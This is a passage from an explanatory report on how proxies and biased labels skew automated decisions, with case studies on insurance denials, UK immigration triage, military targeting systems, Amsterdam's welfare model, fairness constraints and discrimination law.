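Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California. They argue that the system, PxDx, frequently denies claims for necessary care, and that state rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". The House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation after ProPublica's report.

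People who wrongly deny claims seldom find out that they were wrong. PBS News Hour reported, from federal data, that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 100,000. Few appeals could mean that most denials were correct, but many patients may not know they can appeal, or may find it too much trouble for a small bill.

These figures don't show whether the denials hurt one group more than another. Appeals could create such a difference even if the software made mistakes equally often in every group. For example, if patients who speak little English appealed less often, more of the wrong denials they received would stand.

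### The Home Office's "accept" button

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends which case or action immigration officials should consider next. It began as a pilot in 2016, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and its later uses include preparing people's return to other countries and handling failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme.

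The campaign group Privacy International obtained training material for the tool through freedom of information requests. An official who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons, according to the immigration-law website EIN, which cites the Guardian. To accept one, the official clicks a button marked "accept" and confirms that other Home Office systems are up to date (Asian Lite, 2024). Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials facing heavy targets and backlogs could easily end up rubber-stamping recommendations.

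The Home Office declined to comment on whether this design favours acceptance. It describes IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and says that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its individual merits. According to a decision notice from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office also said that IPIC only makes recommendations, has not been trained on data and does no profiling. It added that there are no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject (ICO).

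Without such targets, an official has one less reason to agree with the tool, but agreeing can still save time when there is a backlog. The tool could also be biased despite having no training data, as the ranking rules in Sabre and Apollo were. According to the Home Office, IPIC's rules search a wide pool of records, managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool returns them in order. If a rule put one nationality near the top too often, an official could handle every case on its merits and still not notice, because they would not see the similar cases further down.

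Explanations of rejections can help developers find bad rules, which is one reason to ask only for those. But officials then leave little evidence of how carefully they considered the recommendations they accepted. If they accept 95% of recommendations, for instance, this could mean that the rules are good or that accepting is easy.

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring (Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Lawyers for migrants who supported the complaint said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons, even when the person is in immigration detention. They also said they had seen no evidence that those affected know the tools are processing their data. People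 who don't know about a recommendation can't point out what it left out, so any correction depends on the official, who can accept the recommendation with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it.

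## What happens when the concept is a lawful target in war?

Unlike someone whose case the Home Office's software misjudges, someone whom an armed force wrongly selects for attack has no chance to find a lawyer and challenge the decision. Some armed forces use decision-support systems to suggest whom or what to attack, to find the target, and to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. An officer still makes the final decision, whereas autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention.

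### Legal categories that no sensor records

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), summarises the rules that apply to these decisions. *Distinction* requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

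All three rules depend on constructs. In a war between states, the main question is whether someone is a combatant. In a war against an armed group, combatant status does not technically exist, so whether someone is a lawful target depends mainly on their behaviour and function. A civilian becomes a lawful target by directly participating in hostilities. A drone camera can record a man loading boxes onto a lorry, but not whether the boxes contain ammunition or whether he works for the armed group. "Excessive" is even harder to measure, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit.

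Armies used proxies long before they had computers. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) points out that soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and that a uniform is only evidence of that membership. It is good evidence when states make all their soldiers wear one and nobody else does. Members of armed groups often try to blend in with civilians, so software that looks for them has to combine many weak indicators.

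Wolf calls these indicators "proxy features". They stand in for membership of the armed group, whereas the proxy features in earlier sections carried information about a protected characteristic. One indicator can do both. If most members of an armed group belong to one ethnic minority, the minority's style of dress may help to predict membership of the group, but it also marks the minority's civilians.

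### What stands in for a fighter or a civilian

In an earlier SIPRI paper, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) warn that developers may use age, gender or race as a proxy for combatant status. They cite research on armed forces that assumed men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets, an assumption people can make without software.

Public sources discuss several other proxies:

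| Proxy | What it stands in for | Who may be misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Being a man of fighting age | Membership of an armed group | Civilian men and older boys |
| Young men carrying rifles in a group | Hostile intent | Hunters, or guests firing into the air at a celebration |
| Using prepaid phone cards | Membership of an armed group | Migrant workers |
| Being in a chat group with a known militant | Membership of an armed group | Relatives and neighbours |
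| Often changing phone or address | Membership of an armed group | People who have fled their homes |
| People gathering at a building | A temporary command centre | Worshippers |
| Phone activity | The presence of civilians | People without phones |
| Raised arms | Surrender | People whose injuries or disabilities stop them from raising their arms |

The examples of chat groups and changes of phone or address come from press reports about Israel that Wolf cites. The others come from SIPRI and from an article by two of its researchers, Bruun and Bo. Some of the groups in the last column, such as people who have fled their homes, are inferences from how the proxy works.

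The proxies in the table could cause two kinds of error. Most could make the software mistake a civilian for a fighter. Phone activity could make it overlook civilians, so planners don't count them when estimating the harm from an attack on something nearby. Bruun and Bo give another example of the second kind, in which software misses people in wheelchairs because its training images included too few of them.

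A small difference in how well a proxy fits two groups can matter a great deal when fighters are rare. Suppose an area has 1,000 fighters, 80,000 civilians living at home and 20,000 civilians who have fled from elsewhere. The software relies on changes of phone and address, and it flags 80% of the fighters, 1% of the civilians living at home and 5% of the displaced civilians.

| | People | People flagged |
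|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,000 | 800 |
| Civilians living at home | 80,000 | 800 |
| Displaced civilians | 20,000 | 1,000 |

Displaced people are a fifth of all civilians but more than half of the civilians the software flags. The software flags only 1.8% of all civilians, but 69% of the people it flags are civilians. Either figure could be called its rate of false positives, and Wolf uses the phrase in both senses. Anyone who hears that a targeting system is wrong in a certain percentage of cases needs to know which sense the speaker means.

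The error can also grow even if the software doesn't change. SIPRI notes that conditions change during a long war until the training data no longer match them. If fighting forces another 40,000 of these civilians from their homes, the software will flag 3,400 civilians instead of 1,800.

### Bias over the life of a system

*The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) applies Friedman and Nissenbaum's three kinds of bias to four stages of a military system's life: preparing the data, designing the system, using it and reviewing it afterwards.

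Preexisting bias enters through the data, because someone has to label the characteristics that identify a terrorist suspect and may draw on stereotypes to do so. Bode and Bhila give the example of a system built on the assumption that any devout Muslim is "extreme".

Technical bias arises during design. War is chaotic, and developers lack suitable training data for many of the situations in which commanders make decisions. The software's categories may then be too coarse for what it encounters, or it may recognise rare kinds of people and objects less well than common ones. A model trained on thousands of examples of pick-up trucks with mounted guns, but only a handful carrying irrigation pipes, may not distinguish the two.

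Emergent bias arises when the software is used. Officers interpret its output through their own values, and some trust it too much. A feedback loop can also form, as in predictive policing. If the software keeps marking people of one gender and appearance in one neighbourhood as threats, it can come to treat everyone there who fits that description as a threat. Bode and Bhila add that some systems are meant to lengthen the list of suspects by linking more people to those already on it. If a civilian is listed by mistake, their family and friends could then be added too.

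A review after use could catch these errors. Without one, the biased output becomes data for later decisions. An analyst who sees that a person has been on a list for a year may infer that somebody had good reasons to put them there.

This account helps identify where an error started and who could have prevented it, but it is less useful for judging how common such errors are, because most of its military examples are hypothetical and its evidence comes largely from civilian software.

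The main named example is Project Maven, a US military programme. According to Bode and Bhila, Maven's first purpose was to help label data for the campaign against the Islamic State, so its developers had particular groups of people in mind. They also note that others have questioned how well it identifies the correct targets. Software built for one war may do badly in another. Blanchard and Bruun give a similar example of a threat-detection tool that is trained on data from rural areas and then becomes inaccurate in cities. But Maven's original purpose doesn't show how its later versions perform, and there are no public figures on how often it misidentifies people or whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups.

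### Which legal duties the errors affect

SIPRI's 2025 report links each kind of error to the rules it may break. Mistaking civilians for fighters can breach the principle of distinction and the duty to verify targets. Failing to detect civilians can breach proportionality, because planners then weigh the military advantage against too low an estimate of harm. It can also breach the duty of constant care. According to Bruun and Bo, this duty arguably requires armed forces to consider the whole civilian population, including differences in gender, age, ethnicity and disability.

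Faulty output from a decision-support system leads to these breaches only if someone acts on it. The report's conclusions come from published research, interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical attacks, so they concern what the law would require rather than what any armed force has done.

It is less clear whether a skew is unlawful in itself. International humanitarian law prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning unfavourable treatment based on characteristics such as race, sex or religion. Bode and Bhila think this prohibition clearly covers biased targeting practices. Bruun and Bo say it certainly protects people in the power of a party to the conflict, such as detainees, but that lawyers disagree about whether it applies to the choice of targets.

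Whether the prohibition on adverse distinction applies could matter for a system that makes few mistakes overall but makes most of them about one ethnic group. Under the duty to verify, the main question would be whether the armed force could feasibly have made fewer mistakes. If the prohibition also applied, the force might have to justify why most of the mistakes were about one group, as well as how many it made.

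### Lavender

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing interviews with unnamed sources, described a system called Lavender. According to Wolf's summary, the Israeli military reportedly used it to look for members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among most of Gaza's 2.33 million residents. The software learned the characteristics of known members, searched for them in everyone else, and gave almost every person a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target. A second system, called "Where's Daddy?", then reportedly alerted operators when the person reached home, where the attack would take place.

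The facts are disputed. Israel responded to the media reports by arguing that critics should consider the wider targeting process, in which its staff verify targets as they would without such software. Wolf uses the magazine's account as an illustration, without assuming it is true.

If the account is accurate, the rating measured how closely someone resembled the members Israeli intelligence already knew about. This is another case of selective labels. Blanchard and Bruun give a similar example, in which data correctly record where an armed force has targeted terrorist cells, but the force found more cells in the places it watched more closely.

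According to +972's sources, human operators checked only that a person was male before adding them to the target list. The armed groups had no known female operatives, so the operators would treat a woman's name as a mistake by the software. If the software proposed 100 civilians by mistake, 30 women and 70 men, this check would catch all the women and none of the men. Experiments conflict on whether haste makes people rely more on software, but this check would miss the 70 men however long the operator spent on it.

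Wolf distinguishes two ways an operator can catch errors. One is to check a feature that the software has not used, as in the reported check of the person's sex. The other is to look at some of the underlying data and ask whether the proposal seems right, which requires time, training and software that people can understand. An operator could reject a proposal because the man had changed address four times under evacuation orders, but only if the operator could see that information.

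Finding the person afterwards can require another proxy. An armed force that tracks a target's phone may attack whoever is carrying it, such as the target's brother, even if its target list is perfect. Wolf adds that waiting until someone is at home would seem to maximise the harm to other people there, although a different legal duty governs that choice.

Wolf's main legal argument is that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, including the choice of indicators and the threshold. An armed force can't satisfy it merely by having an officer approve each proposal at the end. Wolf illustrates the choice of threshold with a system for which 99% of people who show every indicator are lawful targets, but only half of lawful targets show every indicator. At the strictest threshold, which requires every indicator, one in every 100 people the system selected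 would not be a lawful target, and it would miss half of the lawful targets. At a lower threshold, it would find more lawful targets but also select more civilians.

Wolf interprets a precaution as "feasible" if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. For example, a precaution might halve the number of errors but delay attacks. If a system is wrong about 20% of the people it selects, the precaution spares 100 civilians for every 1,000 people selected. If the system is wrong about 1%, the precaution spares five. The law might therefore require the precaution in the first case but not in the second. Wolf concludes that an armed force should begin by measuring how often its chosen indicators are wrong. A single average error rate would not reveal a skew, as the example of displaced people shows.

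### A ceiling on civilian deaths

Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that AI tools continue a longer trend of turning proportionality into arithmetic. The main example is the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a limit on expected civilian deaths that a military sets in advance. If planners expect fewer deaths, a commander may approve the strike without asking a superior. The United States used such values, as did some allies in joint operations, but it had removed them from its doctrine by 2018.

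Dorsey also cites reports that Israel used a value of this kind in Gaza. An operator told +972 that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed without special permission, even if 20 civilians would die. The operator said the principle of proportionality "did not exist" in practice.

A ceiling counts only deaths, while the legal rule also covers injuries and damage to civilian property. The rule also requires planners to weigh this harm against the military advantage of the particular attack. Planners can set a higher ceiling for more important targets, but two fighters of the same rank will have the same ceiling even if one is about to fire a rocket and the other has been off duty for months. Killing 15 civilians to attack the second might well be excessive even if the ceiling is 20.

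The estimate that planners compare with the ceiling can be skewed too. Suppose software counts civilians by their phones, as in SIPRI's example, and planners assume that an attack would kill everyone it counts. Let *N* be the number of civilians in the area and *p* the share whose phones the software detects. The estimate is *pN*, so an attack stays within a ceiling of 20 if

N ≤ 20 / p

In a neighbourhood where the software detects 80% of people, an attack could kill up to 25 without exceeding the ceiling. In a poorer neighbourhood where it detects 40%, an attack could kill up to 50. This is the same mechanism as in the hospital example. Planners could correct the estimate if they knew *p* for each neighbourhood, but *p* will change as people flee or lose electricity.

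Software that estimates how a weapon affects the body can have a similar fault. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if it treats the male body as typical, it could misjudge the harm to people with other body types.

Dorsey's central objection is that proportionality requires judgement, and better counting would not answer it. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would decide in the circumstances, with the information available. Dorsey fears that commanders will anchor on a number, and that those who repeatedly follow recommendations will lose the ability to assess proportionality themselves. Testing this prediction would require comparing how commanders judge the same attacks with and without the numbers.

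A ceiling does require somebody to estimate how many civilians will die, and it sends the attacks with the highest estimates to a more senior officer. Without one, a commander might approve an attack on a vague impression that few people were nearby. A ceiling can therefore be a useful alarm, provided nobody treats an estimate below it as proof that the attack is lawful, which officers in a hurry may well do.

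Wolf's demand for measured error rates is compatible with Dorsey's objection to quantification because they concern different questions. Whether a person belongs to an armed group is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the answer, so it makes sense to ask how often software gets it wrong. But judging whether 15 deaths are excessive depends on values, so no later discovery could show that a formula had calculated the answer correctly.

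### Would people do better without the software?

Any criticism of these systems has to consider what armed forces would do without them. An officer with ten minutes to review several hours of drone video may miss a family sheltering behind a building. Software could search all of the video and mark every person for the officer to check. Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

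People also rely on crude proxies. An officer who assumes that every young man near a roadside bomb is a fighter may be less accurate than a model with 50 indicators, and may not realise he is making an assumption. Developers can test a model on thousands of past cases before anyone uses it and correct it for every user at once, which they can't do with an officer's hunches. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must select more civilians as targets than people would. Wolf's example of a misidentified target is the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which was struck during the Kosovo war after being mistaken for another building.

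This argument has merit, but a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose staff working by hand select 100 people for attack and are wrong about 10% of them, while staff with software select 1,000 and are wrong about 5%. The software halves the error rate, but the number of civilians selected rises from 10 to 50. Bruun and Bo argue that speed and scale also leave users less time to notice a biased recommendation. Whether the extra attacks leave civilians worse off overall also depends on what the armed force would have done without the software, which might have been to shell the whole district.

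No public data compare the error rates of people who use such software with those of people who don't, either overall or for particular groups of civilians. A fair test would give both groups the same cases and then establish who each person was. Identifying people this way is often impossible in a war zone, and investigators may fall back on the same proxies. If they conclude that a dead man was a fighter because of his age and contacts, their records will match the software's output whether or not it was correct.

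## Which repairs have worked, and what does the law require?

The best tests of repairs come from civilian systems, because it is easier to find out whom a program misjudged in a hospital or a welfare office than in a war. Developers can change what the software predicts, what information it receives or how they train it, and organisations can change how their staff use the output. Changing what the software predicts has produced the most convincing results so far.

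### Asking patients about their pain

Predicting illness instead of cost reduced the bias in the health-cost software. A study of knee pain replaced a different proxy target, expert judgement.

Doctors usually judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away the joint, from a radiologist's grading of an X-ray. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade doesn't reflect.

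Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a knee X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. All were aged 45 to 79 and had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it.

According to US National Academies slides about the study, the standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's scores accounted for 43%. For example, if Black patients' pain were 10 points worse on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same model score. The model accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, with a margin of error from 3.2 to 11.8. It also accounted for 2.0 times as much of the income gap in pain and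 3.6 times as much of the education gap.

The model used only X-rays, so these results suggest that some of the unexplained pain had a visible cause that the standard grade missed. According to the slides, using the model's score to decide treatment eligibility would double the share of knees that qualify among Black patients in severe pain.

The improvement depended on training data from a diverse group of patients. In the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, by contrast, more records of a disadvantaged group did little good if the labels were biased. Pierson's labels came from the patients themselves, which may be why diversity helped.

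The study analysed existing records, so it doesn't show that patients would do better if doctors used the score. More than half of the racial gap also remained unexplained. Reported pain is itself a proxy, since people describe similar pain differently. The main obstacle to copying this repair is a shortage of suitable data. Hospitals have plenty of X-rays with radiologists' reports, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find, according to the slides.

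### Giving the model only what experts look for

Often no better label exists. A university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, so a model of "quality" usually has to learn from past admissions decisions. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) kept a biased label and changed the model's inputs.

Researchers took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which staff had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then created biased copies by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points. After training models on the biased scores, they examined the top 20% of applicants each model would admit.

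The first model used *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that represent a document's content. The inputs had no field for gender, but a second model could infer gender from them with an AU-ROC of 0.996. At the highest level of bias, the first model admitted almost no women. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender lowered the AU-ROC only to 0.81.

The researchers then worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 things worth knowing about an applicant, such as the clarity of the essays, grades in particular subjects and the strength of each recommendation. A language model scored every application on each item, and a new prediction model used only those scores. Changing an applicant's apparent gender had almost no effect on this model's predictions. The share of women it admitted stayed stable as the bias in the labels grew, and the people it admitted had better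 original scores than those chosen by the other methods tested.

A real university would have only the biased scores, so an ordinary test would have led it to reject the rubric model. That model was worse than the other models at predicting the biased scores but better at predicting the original ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' work on extra inputs explains how this can happen.

Another repair in the same study backfired. The researchers scored each application twice, once with the applicant presented as a man and once as a woman, and averaged the results, which guarantees that apparent gender has no effect. But even with the original labels, the embedding model had scored applications 0.67 points higher when they were presented as women's. The researchers think the embeddings left out something relevant that was more common among women, such as details of past academic performance, so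 gender partly served as a proxy for it. Averaging removed the advantage without restoring the missing information, and the model's scores for women were then too low.

Islev and colleagues suggest that missing information could also explain why Amazon's recruiting models marked down the word "women's". If so, even perfectly fair hiring records might not have fixed the models.

The experiment's design favoured the rubric because the staff whose scores counted as correct also helped choose its items, and because the added bias depended only on gender. Real prejudice can also depend on the rubric's items. In an example from the paper, women do more public service than men, so a model trained on labels biased against women may learn to give public service too little weight. The rubric would not remove this bias, but it does give people a list of inputs whose weights they can question.

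### Why equal error rates can leave the harm in place

Many developers keep the label and the inputs and add a *fairness constraint*, a rule that the model must treat groups alike by some measure. A common one, *equal opportunity*, requires the model to find the same share of the qualified people in each group. But the developers use the same label to decide who is qualified.

If a model reproduces its labels perfectly, as in the earlier example of hospital costs, it makes no recorded errors, so the constraint changes nothing. The constraint can do harm when the labels are wrong more often in one group. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) show this in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* with a small invented data set. The data could describe a college that knows only whether applicants passed a test and whether a teacher recommended them. Group A's labels are accurate, but a quarter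 of group B's are wrong, some falsely positive and others falsely negative.

| Applicants with | Group A | Group B | Selected without the constraint | Selected with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 unqualified | 300 unqualified | No | No |
| Recommendation only | 100 unqualified | 100 qualified | No | Yes |
| Test only | 100 qualified | 100 qualified | Yes | No |
| Both | 100 qualified | 100 qualified | Yes | Yes |

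For group B, the labels mark 75 people in each row as qualified, including 75 of the 300 who have neither. By these labels, the unconstrained model finds 100% of the qualified people in group A and 50% in group B. The constrained model finds 50% in each, so the developers would see the gap disappear.

In reality, the first model finds 100% of the qualified people in A and 67% in B, while the constrained model finds 50% and 67%. With the constraint, the college admits no more qualified people from B, rejects half of the qualified people in A, and admits 100 unqualified people instead.

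Equal opportunity can also work well when the labels are wrong in only one direction. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, it then leads to the best possible model. Suppose two groups each have 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people, and 40 of the qualified people in group B are wrongly recorded as unqualified. A model that correctly selects all the qualified people will select all 100 people recorded as qualified in group A and all 60 in group B, so it satisfies equal opportunity.

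The same model would fail *equalised odds*, a stricter constraint that also requires selecting the same share of unqualified people from each group. According to the records, the model selects none of the 100 unqualified people in A but 40 of the 140 in B.

*Demographic parity* requires the model to select the same share of each group, so developers can check it without using labels. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that it withstood labelling errors better than constraints based on error rates. But equal selection is right only if the groups are equally qualified. Islev and colleagues warn that demographic parity can penalise a group whose applicants are stronger, and that in the United States it might count as illegal balancing by sex or race.

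Wrong labels also make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that mark which parts of an image belong to an object. When the researchers raised the level of error they added to the labels from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against those labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones.

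Choosing a constraint therefore requires knowing something about how the labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues propose estimating each group's label error rate and using it to correct both the training and the constraint, which improved accuracy and fairness in their experiments. Islev and colleagues object that such corrections depend on strong assumptions about how the bias arose. Ceccon and colleagues recommend looking for several possible labels and choosing the least biased. They also recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled records of disadvantaged groups for testing.

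### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried many of the recommended repairs in one system. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the project developed. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on city data.

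Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits, compared with Rotterdam's 315. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs but still opposed the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

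The label remained weak. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications were "investigation worthy". Lighthouse Reports found that the city had admitted this label was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The first model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality very differently:

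| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants needing no investigation whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harsher on Dutch applicants by the fourth. The results differ because a larger share of the non-Dutch applications were labelled worthy of investigation (about 60%, against 47%). If caseworkers had been too suspicious of foreigners, some of those labels were wrong, and the true burden on non-Dutch applicants was even heavier than the table shows.

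The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It did this by *reweighting*, which makes some records count more than others in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 are labelled worthy of investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 are. Each of the 40 would count as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83. The remaining Western applicants would count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western applicants as 1.25, so about half of each group would be labelled worthy of investigation. This changes the averages that the model learns, but does not show which of the 60 the caseworkers had labelled unfairly.

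In tests with no consequences for applicants, reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities, but parents became more likely to be wrongly flagged relative to other applicants. The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and selected cases better than staff did.

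Neither claim proved true when the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023. The model increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The earlier tests had shown the opposite pattern in both comparisons.

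Investigations probably rose because the model was trained on data in which half the cases were suspicious, so it gave ordinary applicants scores that were too high. A higher threshold could have corrected this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in nine even if the model treated men and women alike.

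The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The project's manager had wanted another year or so to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

Going back to caseworkers did not make Amsterdam's process fair. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Few organisations measure the bias of their staff before they introduce software, and Amsterdam could not have judged its model properly without doing so. The city has since postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times.

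Some critics thought the city was repairing the wrong thing. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build software to find people entitled to welfare who haven't applied. The proxies in such a system could still fit some groups badly, but a mistake would usually mean an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it.

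### Making users think first

Changing the software's interface is easier than finding a better label. One such change is to add a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. The software might ask for the user's own answer first, delay its recommendation or show it only on request.

Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing people an explanation for each recommendation. But participants did not perform better with the designs they trusted or liked more. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the protection an applicant gets could depend on who handles the case.

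The designs also take time, and many organisations buy the software to save time. A manager who needs faster decisions and whose staff dislike the extra step has two reasons to remove it.

*To Trust or to Think* measured overreliance in general and did not test whether such designs reduce bias against a group. They should help most when users know something the software doesn't, as the Allegheny call workers did. Recording people's first answers also lets an organisation compare them with the final answers over thousands of cases and see whether the software shifts decisions against one group, which no individual user can see.

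Replacing a biased model with a better one also does little if users ignore the software. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received recommendations on which employment programme would suit each jobseeker, but largely ignored them.

### Discrimination law

In European law, *indirect discrimination* occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or practice disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it (O'Sullivan, 2026, *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*). An organisation can defend the rule or practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

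The American counterpart is *disparate impact*. If an employer's practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt an equally effective practice that excludes fewer people.

Both rules suit cases involving hidden proxies because a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. A less biased proxy target can also be evidence against the employer, since it may be the alternative practice the employer should have adopted.

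Evidence is hard to find. O'Sullivan points out that people whom a system rejects or flags rarely have access to their score, the training data or the weights. They also see only their own case, so they can't tell whether the system treats their group worse than others.

American law can also restrict repairs. A developer who adds race or sex to a model to correct a skew may be accused of *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Islev and colleagues say their rubric protects strongly against disparate treatment but less strongly against disparate impact, because biased labels can still distort the weights.

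In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told US federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers under the civil rights laws.

The best-known such case about software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminates, and the case was still under way in January 2026, according to O'Sullivan.

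### When a score counts as the decision

Other rules concern human review that exists only in name. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly consented to, but in those cases the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

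Organisations seemed able to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks scores for how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

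The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

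The ruling did not specify how often people must follow a score before it counts as the decision. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, for instance, usually followed one-sided advice but could also read the résumés. A court would have to decide whether they relied heavily on the advice or simply agreed with it. The right to human intervention also does little to correct a skew if the person who intervenes sees the same score and file.

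### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets further duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Article 10 requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. This is close to Jacobs and Wallach's demand that developers state how they turn a construct into a number. Developers must also check for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to correct them.

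A developer who followed Article 10 closely would have to write down, for example, that "fraud" in the records includes honest mistakes. But Ceccon and colleagues complain that policymakers have not defined what developers must do in practice to detect and correct bias. They also note that laws and standards focus on how groups are represented in the data, whereas biased labels did much more harm in their experiments.

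Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly, and to disregard or override the output. Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment suggested that awareness alone may be a weak safeguard.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

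The AI Act also leaves out simple programs that only carry out rules written by people. An airline display like Sabre's, or a formula like the one that adjusted kidney results for race, would probably fall outside the Act. Discrimination law has no such exception, so a hand-written rule that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if the Act does not apply.

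## Are people less dependent on proxies than programs are?

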